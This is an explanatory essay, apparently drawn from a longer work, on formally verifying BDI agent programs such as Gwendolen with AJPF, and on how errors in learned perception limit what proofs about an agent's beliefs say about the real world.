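# Learned Perception and the Beliefs of Formally Verified Agents

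## Verified agent programs and where their beliefs come from

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, distinguish such systems from merely adaptive ones. A legged robot walking in a straight line is adapting if it shortens its steps on ice, but it is making decisions if it can also leave the line to examine an object of interest. Engineers often split this work between a control system, which handles continuous quantities such as speed and fuel pressure, and a small symbolic program, which makes larger choices such as which waypoint to visit next or whether to abandon a manoeuvre. The symbolic program is discrete and fairly short, so it suits formal verification, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automatic search to show that every possible run meets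 a stated requirement.

The agent program chooses what to do based on its beliefs, which are statements about its surroundings, such as that an obstacle is near or that a thruster has failed. A belief can be false. Many beliefs come from sensor data, and in newer systems a neural network often interprets that data for the program. A proof about the program takes the beliefs as given, so its practical value depends on how often they are true.

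### The agent and its reasoning cycle

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program whose choices are written in terms of beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The idea comes from Michael Bratman's philosophical account of how people reason about what to do. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System appeared in 1987 and a wide range of BDI programming languages followed it.

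An interpreter runs the agent by repeating a cycle. It polls the sensors for percepts, which are items of information from outside the agent, and updates the stored beliefs to match. A new belief or a new goal is an event. The interpreter searches the agent's plan library for plans that the event triggers and whose conditions hold, picks one, and adds it to the intentions. It then carries out the next step of an intention, which may be an action in the world. Real interpreters divide the cycle into more stages and also process messages from other agents.

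Gwendolen is a BDI language whose designers meant its programs to be open to verification. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use it for a simplified earthquake rescue on a grid, where one robot searches for a buried person and another lifts the rubble. One of the lifting robot's plans is:

```
+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), ~B at(X,Y), ~B clear }
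    ← move_to(X,Y), +at(X,Y);
```

The part before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign means an addition and the exclamation mark means a goal, so the plan becomes relevant when the robot acquires the goal of freeing the human. The part in braces is the guard, which holds when the robot believes that the human is at some square (X,Y), does not believe that it is at that square itself, and does not believe that the rubble is clear. The part after the arrow is the body, in which the robot moves to the square and then adds the belief that it is there. Capital letters are variables, which the interpreter fills in by matching them against current beliefs. The sign `~B` means only that the belief is absent, so a percept that never arrives has the same effect on this guard as a percept of "not clear".

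The last step of that body uses no sensor. The robot believes it is at the square because it ran the move command, so the belief would be false if its wheels slipped. Beliefs can also come from messages, as when the searching robot reports a find to the lifter, or from rules of inference, as when the searcher concludes that the area is empty because it believes every square is empty. The searcher's belief that a human is in the current square can come only from perception, because none of its plans or rules can produce it.

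### The engines around the agent

Dennis and colleagues also applied their method to satellites that fly in formation, and that system's architecture is a common reference point for verified agents. The agent makes the high-level decisions, and three components they call engines surround it.

The physical engine is an ordinary feedback controller that reads the sensors and drives the satellite in real time. The continuous engine does numerical work on request, such as computing a path to a given place in the formation. The abstraction engine sits between these two and the agent, and turns continuous data into discrete statements. For example, a control system may hold the value 65.3 for a thruster's fuel pressure, while the agent needs only to know whether the thruster is broken. The abstraction engine writes its statements into a set of shared beliefs that the agent reads. It also turns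 the agent's requests into instructions for the other two engines.

Each thruster in the satellite has two fuel lines. When one ruptures, its pressure drops, and the abstraction engine adds the belief that the thruster is broken. That belief triggers a plan in the agent that includes changing lines. The abstraction engine passes the instruction to the physical engine, which operates the valves.

This arrangement helps verification because everything the sensors contribute to the agent's beliefs passes through the abstraction engine, so a verifier can read the engine's code and list every belief that could come from the sensors. For a single satellite the list had four entries: being close to a position, a thruster being broken, which fuel line a thruster was using, and having a path to a position. This abstraction engine was handwritten code. A neural network in its place still has a fixed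 list of possible outputs, but nobody can tell from its code when each output will appear.

The same structure can be very small. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) puts a Gwendolen agent in charge of emergency stops on a wheeled robot for nuclear inspection. The agent's abstraction layer is a few lines of Java that take the shortest distance in a laser scan and create the percept `too_close` if that distance is under 5 centimetres. The agent's only plan is to stop the robot.

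### Model checking an agent program

Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a program or model to see whether a logical property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the checker can usually return a run that violates it. Many model checkers require an engineer to write a separate model of the system, but Java PathFinder checks Java programs directly. It is a modified virtual machine that can return to any point where execution could have gone differently and try the alternative. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends it to agent languages whose interpreters run in Java, such as Gwendolen. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) say the main benefit of this approach is that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation.

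Verifiers write the properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "always", at every moment from now on. The operator ◇ means "eventually", at some moment. AJPF adds an operator **B** for belief, so that **B** *f* holds at a point in a run if *f* follows from the agent's beliefs at that point. Further operators cover goals, intentions, actions and percepts. Benjumea and colleagues checked this property of their stopping agent:

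□ (**B** too_close → ◇ **B** stopped)

In words, whenever the agent comes to believe that an obstacle is too close, it will at some later point believe that it has stopped. The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately, but AJPF's logic cannot express explicit timing, so the verified property would also hold for an agent that stopped an hour later. Both halves of the formula concern the agent's beliefs, not the actual distance or speed.

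Much of the strength of AJPF's results comes from how the agent under test gets its percepts. Dennis and colleagues replaced the outside world with a small program that returns random percepts on each request, and AJPF explores every possible outcome of each random choice. In the rescue example, each time the searching robot polls its sensors, it either sees a human or does not, and AJPF checks both cases. This let them show that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. The result holds for any sequence of sightings, including ones that no real collapsed building would produce.

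The checker explores combinations of only those percepts that the verifier chooses to supply. In the satellite study, these could change only when the agent took an action, because Dennis and colleagues assumed for simplicity that reasoning takes no time. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Checking one property of a satellite whose thrusters never failed took 33 states and 10 seconds, while checking a property that allowed any of the three thrusters to fail took 16,609 states and about 79 minutes. A stronger result, that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position despite a failure, required added assumptions about repairs. Stating these for all three thrusters made the problem too large, so Dennis and colleagues checked the result with failures in only one thruster. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) also describes AJPF as particularly slow.

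The satellite check still found faults that simulation and testing had missed. Dennis and colleagues had to add plans for cases where information changed quickly, such as when a thruster the agent had repaired was reported broken again.

### Classifiers, fusion and Markov models

Benjumea and colleagues point out that AJPF does not support probabilities. It can follow the branch where a percept arrives and the branch where it does not, but it assigns neither a probability. Learned perception is correct at some rate, and reasoning about that rate requires a few more terms.

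A **neural classifier** is a function that maps an input, such as a camera image, to one label from a fixed list. Training fits its parameters, often millions of them, to labelled examples. The classifier will be wrong on some inputs, and its designers usually cannot predict which ones.

A **confidence score** is the number, normally between 0 and 1, that a classifier gives to the label it picks. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and scale the scores to add up to 1. This scaling does not ensure that labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

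**Sensor fusion** combines readings from several sensors, or from one sensor over time, into a single estimate. A car might match a pedestrian in a camera image with an object at a certain range in a laser scan. The combined estimate is usually better than either reading alone, but a condition that degrades both readings, such as heavy fog, can degrade the estimate too.

A **discrete-time Markov chain** is a set of states together with a table of probabilities for moving from each state to every state, including itself, in one time step. Each row of the table adds up to one, and the probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with two ordinary states and an error state that the system never leaves. From state 1, the system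 stays put with probability 0.6, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.2. From state 2, it moves to state 1 with probability 0.2, stays put with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.1. Starting in state 1, the probability of failure within two steps is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. This chain eventually fails with probability 1, so the useful figure is the probability of failure within a stated number of steps.

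A **Markov decision process** adds choice to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A controller that someone is designing may make the choices, or the choices may represent something unknown in the environment. In the second case, the analyst looks for the worst result over all the ways of choosing.

**Probabilistic model checking** computes the probability that a property holds, whereas ordinary model checking determines only whether it holds. The best-known tools are PRISM and Storm. A typical query is for the probability of eventually reaching an error state. For a Markov decision process, the tool returns the highest or lowest probability over all possible choices.

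### TaxiNet

Much of the research on perception errors in verified systems uses TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It takes a colour picture from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and that line in degrees. A controller uses both estimates to steer the aircraft, which changes where the camera takes its next picture, so the system is a closed loop.

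Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, took two safety limits from their industrial partner. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because beyond that it has left the taxiway, and its heading must never be more than 35 degrees off, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre back. To make the system small enough for PRISM, they divided the safe range of each number into bands:

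| Quantity | State | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error | 3 (far left) | −8.0 m to −4.8 m |
| | 1 (left) | −4.8 m to −1.6 m |
| | 0 (centre) | −1.6 m to 1.6 m |
| | 2 (right) | 1.6 m to 4.8 m |
| | 4 (far right) | 4.8 m to 8.0 m |
| Heading error | 1 (pointing left) | −35° to −11.67° |
| | 0 (straight) | −11.67° to 11.66° |
| | 2 (pointing right) | 11.66° to 35° |

That makes fifteen safe combinations, and anything outside them is an error. TaxiNet outputs continuous numbers, so the analysis uses the same bands to turn it into a classifier. The complete model is a discrete-time Markov chain in which the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. PRISM computes the probability of breaking each limit within a chosen number of steps.

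The controller in this model is a table of nine rules, not a BDI agent. For each combination of estimated side (left, centre or right) and estimated heading, the table gives one of three commands: go straight, turn left or turn right. The controller has no goals or plans and carries nothing over from one step to the next, whereas a belief in a BDI agent stays until something removes it. TaxiNet's error rates therefore cannot simply be transferred to an agent program. However, perception has the same role in both, since the controller acts on the estimated state as an agent acts on its beliefs.

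In the discrete model, one wrong estimate can make the aircraft exceed the 35-degree limit in a single step. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but pointing left. The table's command for that state is to turn right. If the network instead estimates that the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing straight, the command is to turn left, which takes the aircraft past the limit because it is already pointing left.

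Later studies keep the taxiing task but change other parts of the setup. Watson and colleagues use the same network and bands but analyse bright and dark images separately. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) keeps the five-by-three grid but uses a newly trained network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses another network, TinyTaxiNet, and a steering angle that varies continuously with the two estimates. Each study's failure probability depends on the network, images and controller used, so differences between these figures do not show which method of analysis is better.

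## What a proof about beliefs says about the world

The property that AJPF checked for the nuclear inspection robot links one belief to another. It is a belief-level guarantee, a proved property of what the agent does given its beliefs. A world-level guarantee is a proved property of what happens in the environment, such as the robot stopping before it hits anything. To derive a world-level guarantee from a belief-level one, a verifier needs a perception assumption, a stated link between the agent's beliefs and the facts.

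Dennis and colleagues deliberately chose to prove guarantees about an agent's beliefs. A conventional safety requirement has the form □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and proving it requires a model of whatever could cause the bad thing. They replace it with □ **B** ¬bad, which concerns only what the agent believes. Likewise, they replace ◇ good, meaning that something good eventually happens, with ◇ **B** good. The proof then doesn't need a model of the environment, and they accept that the guarantees therefore cover the system's decisions but not its effects on the outside world.

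### Believing it is safe and not believing it is unsafe

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □ **B** ¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but those words strictly describe a different formula, □ ¬**B** bad. The first formula means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, while the second means that it never believes something bad is happening, which is also true of an agent with no beliefs at all. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, the first formula implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first, because the agent may have no belief either way.

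AJPF can check □ ¬**B** bad but not □ **B** ¬bad, because its **B** operator applies only to a single atomic statement, with no negation inside. To express the second property, a verifier has to give the agent a separate belief, such as `safe`, and write the property in terms of that belief.

The two versions need different things from perception before they yield □ ¬bad:

- From □ **B** safe, the verifier needs □ (**B** safe → ¬bad). The agent must never believe that it is safe when it is not.
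- From □ ¬**B** bad, the verifier needs □ (bad → **B** bad). Every bad situation must produce the matching belief, so the detector may not miss any.

A robot whose obstacle detector has come unplugged satisfies □ ¬**B** bad, because no percept ever arrives to give it the belief `bad`. The positive version guards against this only if the agent drops the belief `safe` when percepts stop coming.

In practice a verifier can rarely prove □ **B** safe outright, since AJPF also explores the runs in which the percept `safe` never arrives. The usual property ties the belief to an action. Dennis and colleagues did this for an agent that drives a car at the speed limit behind another car. They built on work by Loos and colleagues, who had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, to show that cars obeying certain rules cannot collide. One rule is that the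 following car may accelerate freely only if the gap passes a test, which depends on both cars' positions and speeds, their braking limits and the reaction time. For the agent, Dennis and colleagues proved:

□ (**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

Here **A** means that the agent takes the action. If the belief `safe` is true whenever the agent holds it, the agent keeps to Loos's rule on accelerating. If the gap is safe but the agent does not believe it, the car brakes unnecessarily and slows down, but still keeps to the rule. The safety argument therefore requires only that the belief be true whenever the agent holds it, while the goal of reaching the speed limit requires the agent to hold the belief whenever it is true. Dennis and colleagues assumed that `safe` was calculated correctly. In their tests, a simulated environment calculated it for the agent, so no sensor had to estimate the distance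 to a real car.

Guarantees of the form ◇ **B** good have another weakness, which the rubble-lifting robot illustrates. Dennis and colleagues describe one version of the robot that concludes the human is free because it has carried out the lifting steps. They could prove that a message from the searcher always leads this version to believe that the human is free. Another version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. Because that report might never come, they could prove only that this version will form the intention to free the human or already believe the human is free. The version that doesn't check its sensors has the stronger guarantee about beliefs, so a verifier who compared the two designs by what AJPF can prove about their beliefs would pick the worse one.

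### The search robot on nine squares

The search-and-rescue example is small enough to follow the whole route from beliefs to the world. The grid is three squares by three, and the human is in one of them. The robot's sensor can detect the human only when both are in the same square. With AJPF supplying random sightings, Dennis and colleagues established this property of the searching robot:

□ ¬**B** human → (◇ **B** at(0,0) ∧ ◇ **B** at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇ **B** at(2,2))

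In words, if the robot never believes that it sees the human, then for each of the nine squares it will at some point believe that it is there. (When they write out all nine squares in the text, they place the brackets so that □ covers the whole formula. A robot that found the human early would violate that version, so it is probably a slip. The version they gave to the theorem prover is the one above.)

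Everything in this property is a belief, apart from the logical symbols. To say something about the human, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **correct_sensors:** the robot believes that it sees the human if, and only if, the two are in the same square.
- **correct_movement:** for every square, the robot believes that it is there if, and only if, it is there.
- **A stationary human:** there is one square in which the human always is.

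`found_human` means that the robot and the human are in the same square and the robot believes that it sees the human. The theorem is that if `correct_sensors` and `correct_movement` always hold and the human is stationary, then `found_human` eventually holds (`◇ found_human`).

The proof has two cases. If the robot at some moment believes that it sees the human, then by correct_sensors the two are in the same square, so it has found the human. If it never believes this, the model-checked property implies that it eventually believes it is in the human's square. By correct_movement it really is there, and so is the human, who never moves. But then correct_sensors implies that the robot believes it sees the human, which is a contradiction. The second case is therefore impossible, so the robot does find the human.

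Dennis and colleagues also proved this automatically with the Logics Workbench, an online prover. Their input represents each belief and each fact as a separate true-or-false variable: nine for the robot's believed position, nine for its actual position, nine for the human's position, and one for the robot's belief that it sees the human. Only correct_sensors and correct_movement connect the belief variables to the others. Without those two lines, the prover can't derive anything about the human.

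The third assumption has nothing to do with perception. Even a robot with perfect sensors and motors can miss a human who crawls from an unsearched square into one it has already searched. Dennis and colleagues point out that they had to state this assumption because the proof fails without it.

The proof uses only one direction of correct_movement, that if the robot believes it is in a square, then it is there. This is false while the robot is travelling, even if its motors work perfectly, because its plans add the belief `at(X,Y)` before calling `move_to(X,Y)`. The theorem therefore treats a move as instantaneous. For a real robot, the assumption would have to be that it arrives and looks before acting on the belief that it is there.

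### Misses and false alarms

The "if, and only if" in correct_sensors joins two separate claims. The first is that there are no false alarms, so if the robot believes it sees the human, the human is there. The second is that there are no misses, so if the human is there, the robot believes it sees them.

The proof uses each claim once. "No false alarms" guarantees that when the robot detects someone, a person is there. "No misses" rules out the run in which the robot searches all nine squares and detects nobody. The table below shows how much of the theorem still holds when one claim fails and the other assumptions are kept.

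| Errors the sensor can make | What still follows |
|---|---|
| None | The robot finds the human |
| False alarms only | The robot eventually believes that it sees the human, but may be in the wrong square |
| Misses only | Every sighting is real, but the robot may search all nine squares and see nobody |
| Both | The robot eventually believes that it sees the human, or believes at some point that it is in each square |

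The last row repeats the model-checked property. Dennis and colleagues also verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. This second property holds in all four rows, but in the "misses only" row the robot can satisfy it and still leave a living person behind.

The program makes a miss permanent. If the robot believes that it is in a square and does not believe that it sees a human, its plan adds the belief that the square is empty before moving on. The robot never goes back, because its rule for choosing the next square skips those it believes to be empty. A false alarm spreads to the other robot, because when the searcher believes that it has found someone, it sends the position to the lifter, which adds the content of the message to its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues proved that the lifter will then come to believe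 that the human is free, assuming that messages always arrive. They did not need to assume that the messages are true, because the conclusion is about the lifter's beliefs.

The sensor also has different numbers of chances to make the two kinds of error. If the human is in the last square searched, the sensor must avoid a false alarm in eight squares and a miss in one. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce misses but increase false alarms. A designer can't use the theorem to choose the right sensitivity, because it requires both error rates to be zero.

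### The case for verifying choices

The fullest argument for working at the level of beliefs is the one that Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) make in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. They think the most important thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They write this as:

**B** (φ → ◇ bad) → ¬**I** φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. (AJPF cannot check the formula in this form because it limits what can follow **B**.) A robot that violates this rule is dangerous on purpose, but one that satisfies it can still cause harm by accident when its beliefs about the world are wrong. The case for verifying the choice rather than the outcome has three main premises.

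No model of the real world is perfect, so nobody can say for certain what an action will lead to. Dennis and colleagues add that a coarse model may differ greatly from the real system, while a detailed one soon becomes too complicated to analyse. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of a satellite that has to stay on a path. Proving that it always believes it is on the path would require an impossibly strong assumption about its surroundings. Instead, engineers can establish that the satellite's sensors will let it notice if it leaves the path, and a model checker can establish that once it notices, it will intend to return.

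In narrow settings this premise is too strong, since Loos and colleagues did prove that their modelled cars cannot collide. A more serious objection is that leaving out the world also leaves out the effect of the agent's actions on what it perceives. This effect occurs in TaxiNet's closed loop, and a robot climbing over rubble may raise dust in front of its own lens. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), which Dennis and Fisher co-wrote, counts the changes a system makes to its own environment among the sources of uncertainty that make verification hard.

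I think the objection about feedback doesn't apply to the belief-level guarantee. AJPF tries every combination of the percepts that the verifier supplies, so it already covers any sequence that the agent's own actions produce, provided the percepts change only at times the verifier allowed. Feedback doesn't undermine the assumption that the sensors are always correct either, because that assumption covers every situation the agent could get into. The objection does apply once a verifier replaces "always correct" with a measured error rate, because that rate depends on which scenes the agent meets, and the agent's actions partly determine those scenes.

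**The theorem makes the assumptions explicit.** When someone models a whole system, the assumptions about the world are buried in an executable model, where, as Dennis and colleagues observe, users and even the modellers may not notice them. Their approach puts these assumptions on the left-hand side of the theorem. The search robot example supports this approach. Anyone can read that the human must not move, and comparing correct_movement with the code shows that the robot believes it has arrived before it sets off.

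An explicit assumption can still be false. "The sensors are always correct" will be false of any learned classifier used for long enough, since even a detector that errs once in ten thousand images will eventually make a mistake. The theorem about the search robot remains true, but it then covers only the runs in which no error occurs, and it does not show how common those runs are.

Dennis and colleagues concede that it is highly probable that nobody can guarantee correct sensor data, and they would like theorems that start from reliability figures. In their example, sensors and actions each have a 98% success rate, and the theorem would conclude that the agent avoids any belief in a bad state 97% of the time. Fisher gave a similar example in Muehlhauser's interview, *Michael Fisher on Verifying Autonomous Systems*. When someone asks a robot a question, the probability that it believes the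 request has been made, and then intends to reply within 30 seconds, is at least 80%. He said that his group could at that time verify agents or verify probabilities, and was working on combining the two. Both examples include probabilities, but their conclusions are still about the agent's beliefs or intentions. An agent could meet the 97% target by failing to notice bad states. A guarantee about the world requires an error rate for the perception assumption itself.

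The claim that assumptions become explicit also depends on people writing them down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, looked at how often they do, in 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance for computer-controlled physical systems. Their general scheme matches the search robot's theorem:

(the model satisfies the abstract guarantee) ∧ (the assumption holds) → (the deployed system satisfies the operational guarantee)

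The survey covers 423 assumptions, each labelled by topic. Sensing and perception together received 8.5% of the labels, and assumptions about models received 53.8%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety claims than of those supporting claims about feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues note that some of the missing perception assumptions may be contained in larger models, but Dennis and colleagues wanted to avoid hidden assumptions of this kind. The survey shows that writing down perception assumptions is far from standard practice, but it is not evidence that people who verify agents are careless, because most of the papers are not about BDI agents.

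**A human operator is judged by the same standard.** We regard a person as acting safely, according to Fisher, Dennis and Webster, if they take account of the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can see. Arguments for certifying aircraft usually assume that a pilot who has the right information and abilities will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely go further. With an agent program, the verifier can examine what the pilot's regulator has to take on trust. For an unmanned aircraft, they translated the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right into:

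□ (**B** objectIsApproaching → **B** direction(right))

They also apply the standard to the rescue robot, writing that if its sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, "this does not make the autonomous system incorrect", because it made the best decisions it could with the information it had.

This seems to me the weakest of the three premises, because it concerns blame. The survivor is no better off if the robot reasoned well, and a true theorem about a misinformed agent may protect nobody. The aircraft formula has the same gap, because an aircraft that never detects the other one complies with it and flies straight on. The comparison with pilots is also incomplete. The certification argument covers a pilot who has appropriate information, and regulators test pilots' eyesight. A person who sees something poorly usually knows that and can look again, whereas the search robot either has the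 belief or lacks it.

The proponents' best reply is that they never offered the theorem as protection on its own. Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide a system's correctness into two questions: whether it makes only correct choices given its beliefs, and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article deals with the first, which matters because wrong choices can do harm even when every belief is true. While trying to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, they found that a message arriving at the wrong moment could make the satellite try to move to two places at once, a fault that better sensors would not have fixed.

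Later work has kept the standard but is more cautious about what it delivers. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes much the same test for all agents, that they make reasonable decisions given what they know and can do. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates properties that an observer can check from an agent's inputs and outputs from properties of how it thinks, which require access to its internal knowledge. It also reports that AI driving agents did not behave rationally in simulated scenarios. Belief-level proofs are therefore useful, because good reasoning cannot be taken for granted, and a BDI program is one of the few kinds of agent whose beliefs a verifier can read directly. Luckcuck and colleagues still recommend BDI agents on these grounds. They suggest translating verified properties into ordinary language for people without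 a formal background, such as that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". The translation must keep the word "believe", or readers will take it as a promise that the robot will reach the goal.

Leahy and colleagues consider the accuracy of beliefs an open problem. They say it is unclear how to verify that a system's abstraction of its environment is correct, or how the abstraction affects its decisions. They also think that any assumptions about the distribution of data reaching the opaque AI components of such systems will very likely be wrong. One of the remedies they call for is a system that can detect, while running, when its original verification no longer applies.

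Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement that a vehicle stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. To meet it, the vehicle must recognise a pedestrian in sensor signals, decide to stop, and carry out the stop, and engineers describe these steps in different terms. Leahy and colleagues think that verifying any one step may be feasible, but that connecting the results is much harder. For conventional machines, engineers start from a target accident rate, such as fewer than one per million hours of daylight motorway driving, and work out how reliable each sensor, actuator and controller must be to achieve it. Leahy and colleagues expect this method to need changes for systems that interpret what they sense and plan their own actions.

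## Turning sensor readings into discrete beliefs

The theorem about the search robot assumes that the sensors are correct, and this one assumption covers every step from a person being in a square to the robot believing `human`. In a working robot, several programs carry out these steps in sequence, and each makes its own kind of mistake. Learned models increasingly handle the perceptual steps. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that researchers propose dozens of new frameworks every year that combine such models with BDI agents.

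### From an image to a belief

Suppose the robot's camera takes ten pictures a second of a square where a person lies half covered by rubble. A detector, usually a neural classifier, picks out regions of each picture and gives each one a label, such as "person" or "debris", and a confidence score. It can miss the person, label the person's region "debris", or report a person who isn't there.

A tracker matches detections from one picture to the next, so the agent gets one person seen for a second rather than ten people. The matched positions also show how fast something is moving. A tracker that matches badly may merge two people into one, or lose a person and start a new track, which has no history and therefore no speed estimate.

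If the robot has a second sensor, a fusion program combines the two results. It may wrongly pair a sound from one place with a shape in another, or treat two reports of one disturbance as separate evidence.

The abstraction layer then turns the result into a statement such as `human(2,1)`, typically when the score exceeds a cut-off (the next section covers how to choose one). The coordinates can be wrong even when the label is right, because different software produces them. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store and shows the levels as green, orange or red. They specify what each main component must guarantee, but they require only that the localisation software, a well-established package, output its estimate of the robot's position.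 If that estimate is wrong, the rover records a correct reading of red for the wrong place.

Next, the interpreter adds the statement to the agent's beliefs. In the standard BDI design, as Agiollo and Omicini describe it, a belief revision function compares new percepts with existing beliefs and makes sure that they don't contradict each other. This keeps the beliefs consistent but not necessarily true. If the robot has wrongly recorded that a square is empty and later correctly sees something there, the function has to give up either the old belief or the new percept.

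The last step is removing beliefs that are no longer true. Dennis and colleagues print most of the code for their satellite's abstraction engine, which removes beliefs in several ways. The engine adds the belief that the thruster is broken when a reading arrives with the fuel pressure below 1, and removes it when a reading arrives with the pressure above 1. Both rules need a new reading, so if the pressure sensor stops sending readings, the agent keeps its last belief. After switching fuel lines, the engine waits a while, then removes `broken` without checking the pressure. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the belief.

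The belief that the satellite is close to its position seems harder to lose. The engine calculates the distance only while this belief is absent. The code includes a rule for removing the belief, but once the belief is in place, nothing in the printed lines recalculates the distance to trigger it. Unless the housekeeping code that Dennis and colleagues left out does this, a satellite that drifted away would still believe it was in position.

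### When no percept arrives

*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the `~` test as negation by failure, because the interpreter counts a statement as false if it cannot find or derive it. This works well when the available information is complete. For example, if a railway timetable shows no train at 3 a.m., a traveller can safely conclude that there is none. A robot's camera, however, does not give a complete list of what is in front of it.

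The search robot's main plan is:

```
+!leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), ~B area_empty, B unchecked(X1,Y1) }
    ← +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1);
```

The first step of the body makes a missed detection permanent by turning it into a positive belief, such as `empty(2,1)`, which the robot later uses as a reason to leave.

The guard `~B human(X,Y)` holds when a thorough scan has detected nobody. It also holds when the detector has missed someone, the camera has failed, or the classifier hasn't finished. The last case could easily happen because, in the cycle that Ferrando and colleagues describe, the interpreter polls the sensors once between plan steps. The robot can arrive, poll once and record the square as empty while the classifier is still processing its first picture.

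The cruise control agent that Ferrando and colleagues use as their example treats a missing belief in two opposite ways within a single rule:

```
can_accelerate :- safe, ~driver_accelerates, ~driver_brakes;
```

If the percept `safe` doesn't arrive, the car may not accelerate, and if the agent loses that belief while driving, it brakes. But if the percept `driver_brakes` doesn't arrive because the pedal sensor is faulty, the rule allows the car to accelerate against the driver's wishes. So for each predicate, the programmer has to decide what the agent should do when no percept arrives, and word the predicate accordingly. The search robot would be safer if its detector had to report `no_human` before the robot could record a square as empty, because the robot would then stay where it is if its camera failed.

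### A value for "unknown"

If `human(X,Y)` and `no_human(X,Y)` are separate percepts, the program can treat the absence of both as a third value, unknown. The robot then needs a plan for the unknown case, such as looking from another side or calling a second robot, because otherwise it would have a goal and no way to pursue it. It also needs a response to receiving both percepts at once, which can happen if they come from different detectors.

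The larger drawback is the increase in states to check. Each time the cruise control agent polls its sensors, the model checker tries every subset of its four percepts, which makes 16 branches. Giving each percept three values makes 81, and replacing each with two percepts that can arrive together makes 256. Over two polls, 16 branches become 256, while 81 become 6,561. The checker merges branches that lead to the same state, so the total grows more slowly, but AJPF is already slow.

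An engineer can reduce the number by having the checker exclude combinations that are assumed never to occur. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a driver who never presses both pedals, which would reduce the 16 subsets to 12. If a real driver presses both, the proof doesn't cover what happens next. Excluding combinations that contain both "yes" and "no" carries the same risk, unless the abstraction layer calculates both from one score and so cannot produce them together.

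The checker will also find a run in which the answer is always "unknown" and the robot never leaves. To prove that the robot eventually leaves, the engineer has to limit the number of looks, say to three, and choose what the robot believes after the last one. If it records the square as empty, the original fault returns after three looks instead of one. If it records the square as unsearched, the verifier can prove that the robot never declares the area empty while any square is still in doubt. That guarantee holds however bad the camera is, but the robot can still declare the area empty if the detector confidently reports `no_human` over a buried person.

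### Combining two detectors

A second detector can settle some of the doubtful cases. Bayes' rule combines the readings by multiplying the initial odds that a person is present by how many times more likely each reading is with a person there than without.

Suppose one person is in one of the nine squares, so the odds for each square start at 1 to 8. The camera's detector reports a person in 90% of the squares that contain one and in 5% of those that don't. For a laser scanner's detector, the rates are 80% and 10%. A "yes" from the camera multiplies the odds by 90/5 = 18, and a "yes" from the scanner by 80/10 = 8. A "no" multiplies them by 10/95 for the camera and 20/90 for the scanner.

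| Camera | Scanner | Odds that a person is there | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
| yes | no | 1 to 2 | 33.3% |
| no | yes | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| no | no | 1 to 342 | 0.3% |

The camera alone would give 69% after a "yes" and 1.3% after a "no", so the scanner helps a lot. But multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the detectors err independently, meaning that once we know whether a person is there, knowing one detector's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. If they do err independently, both miss a person in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases.

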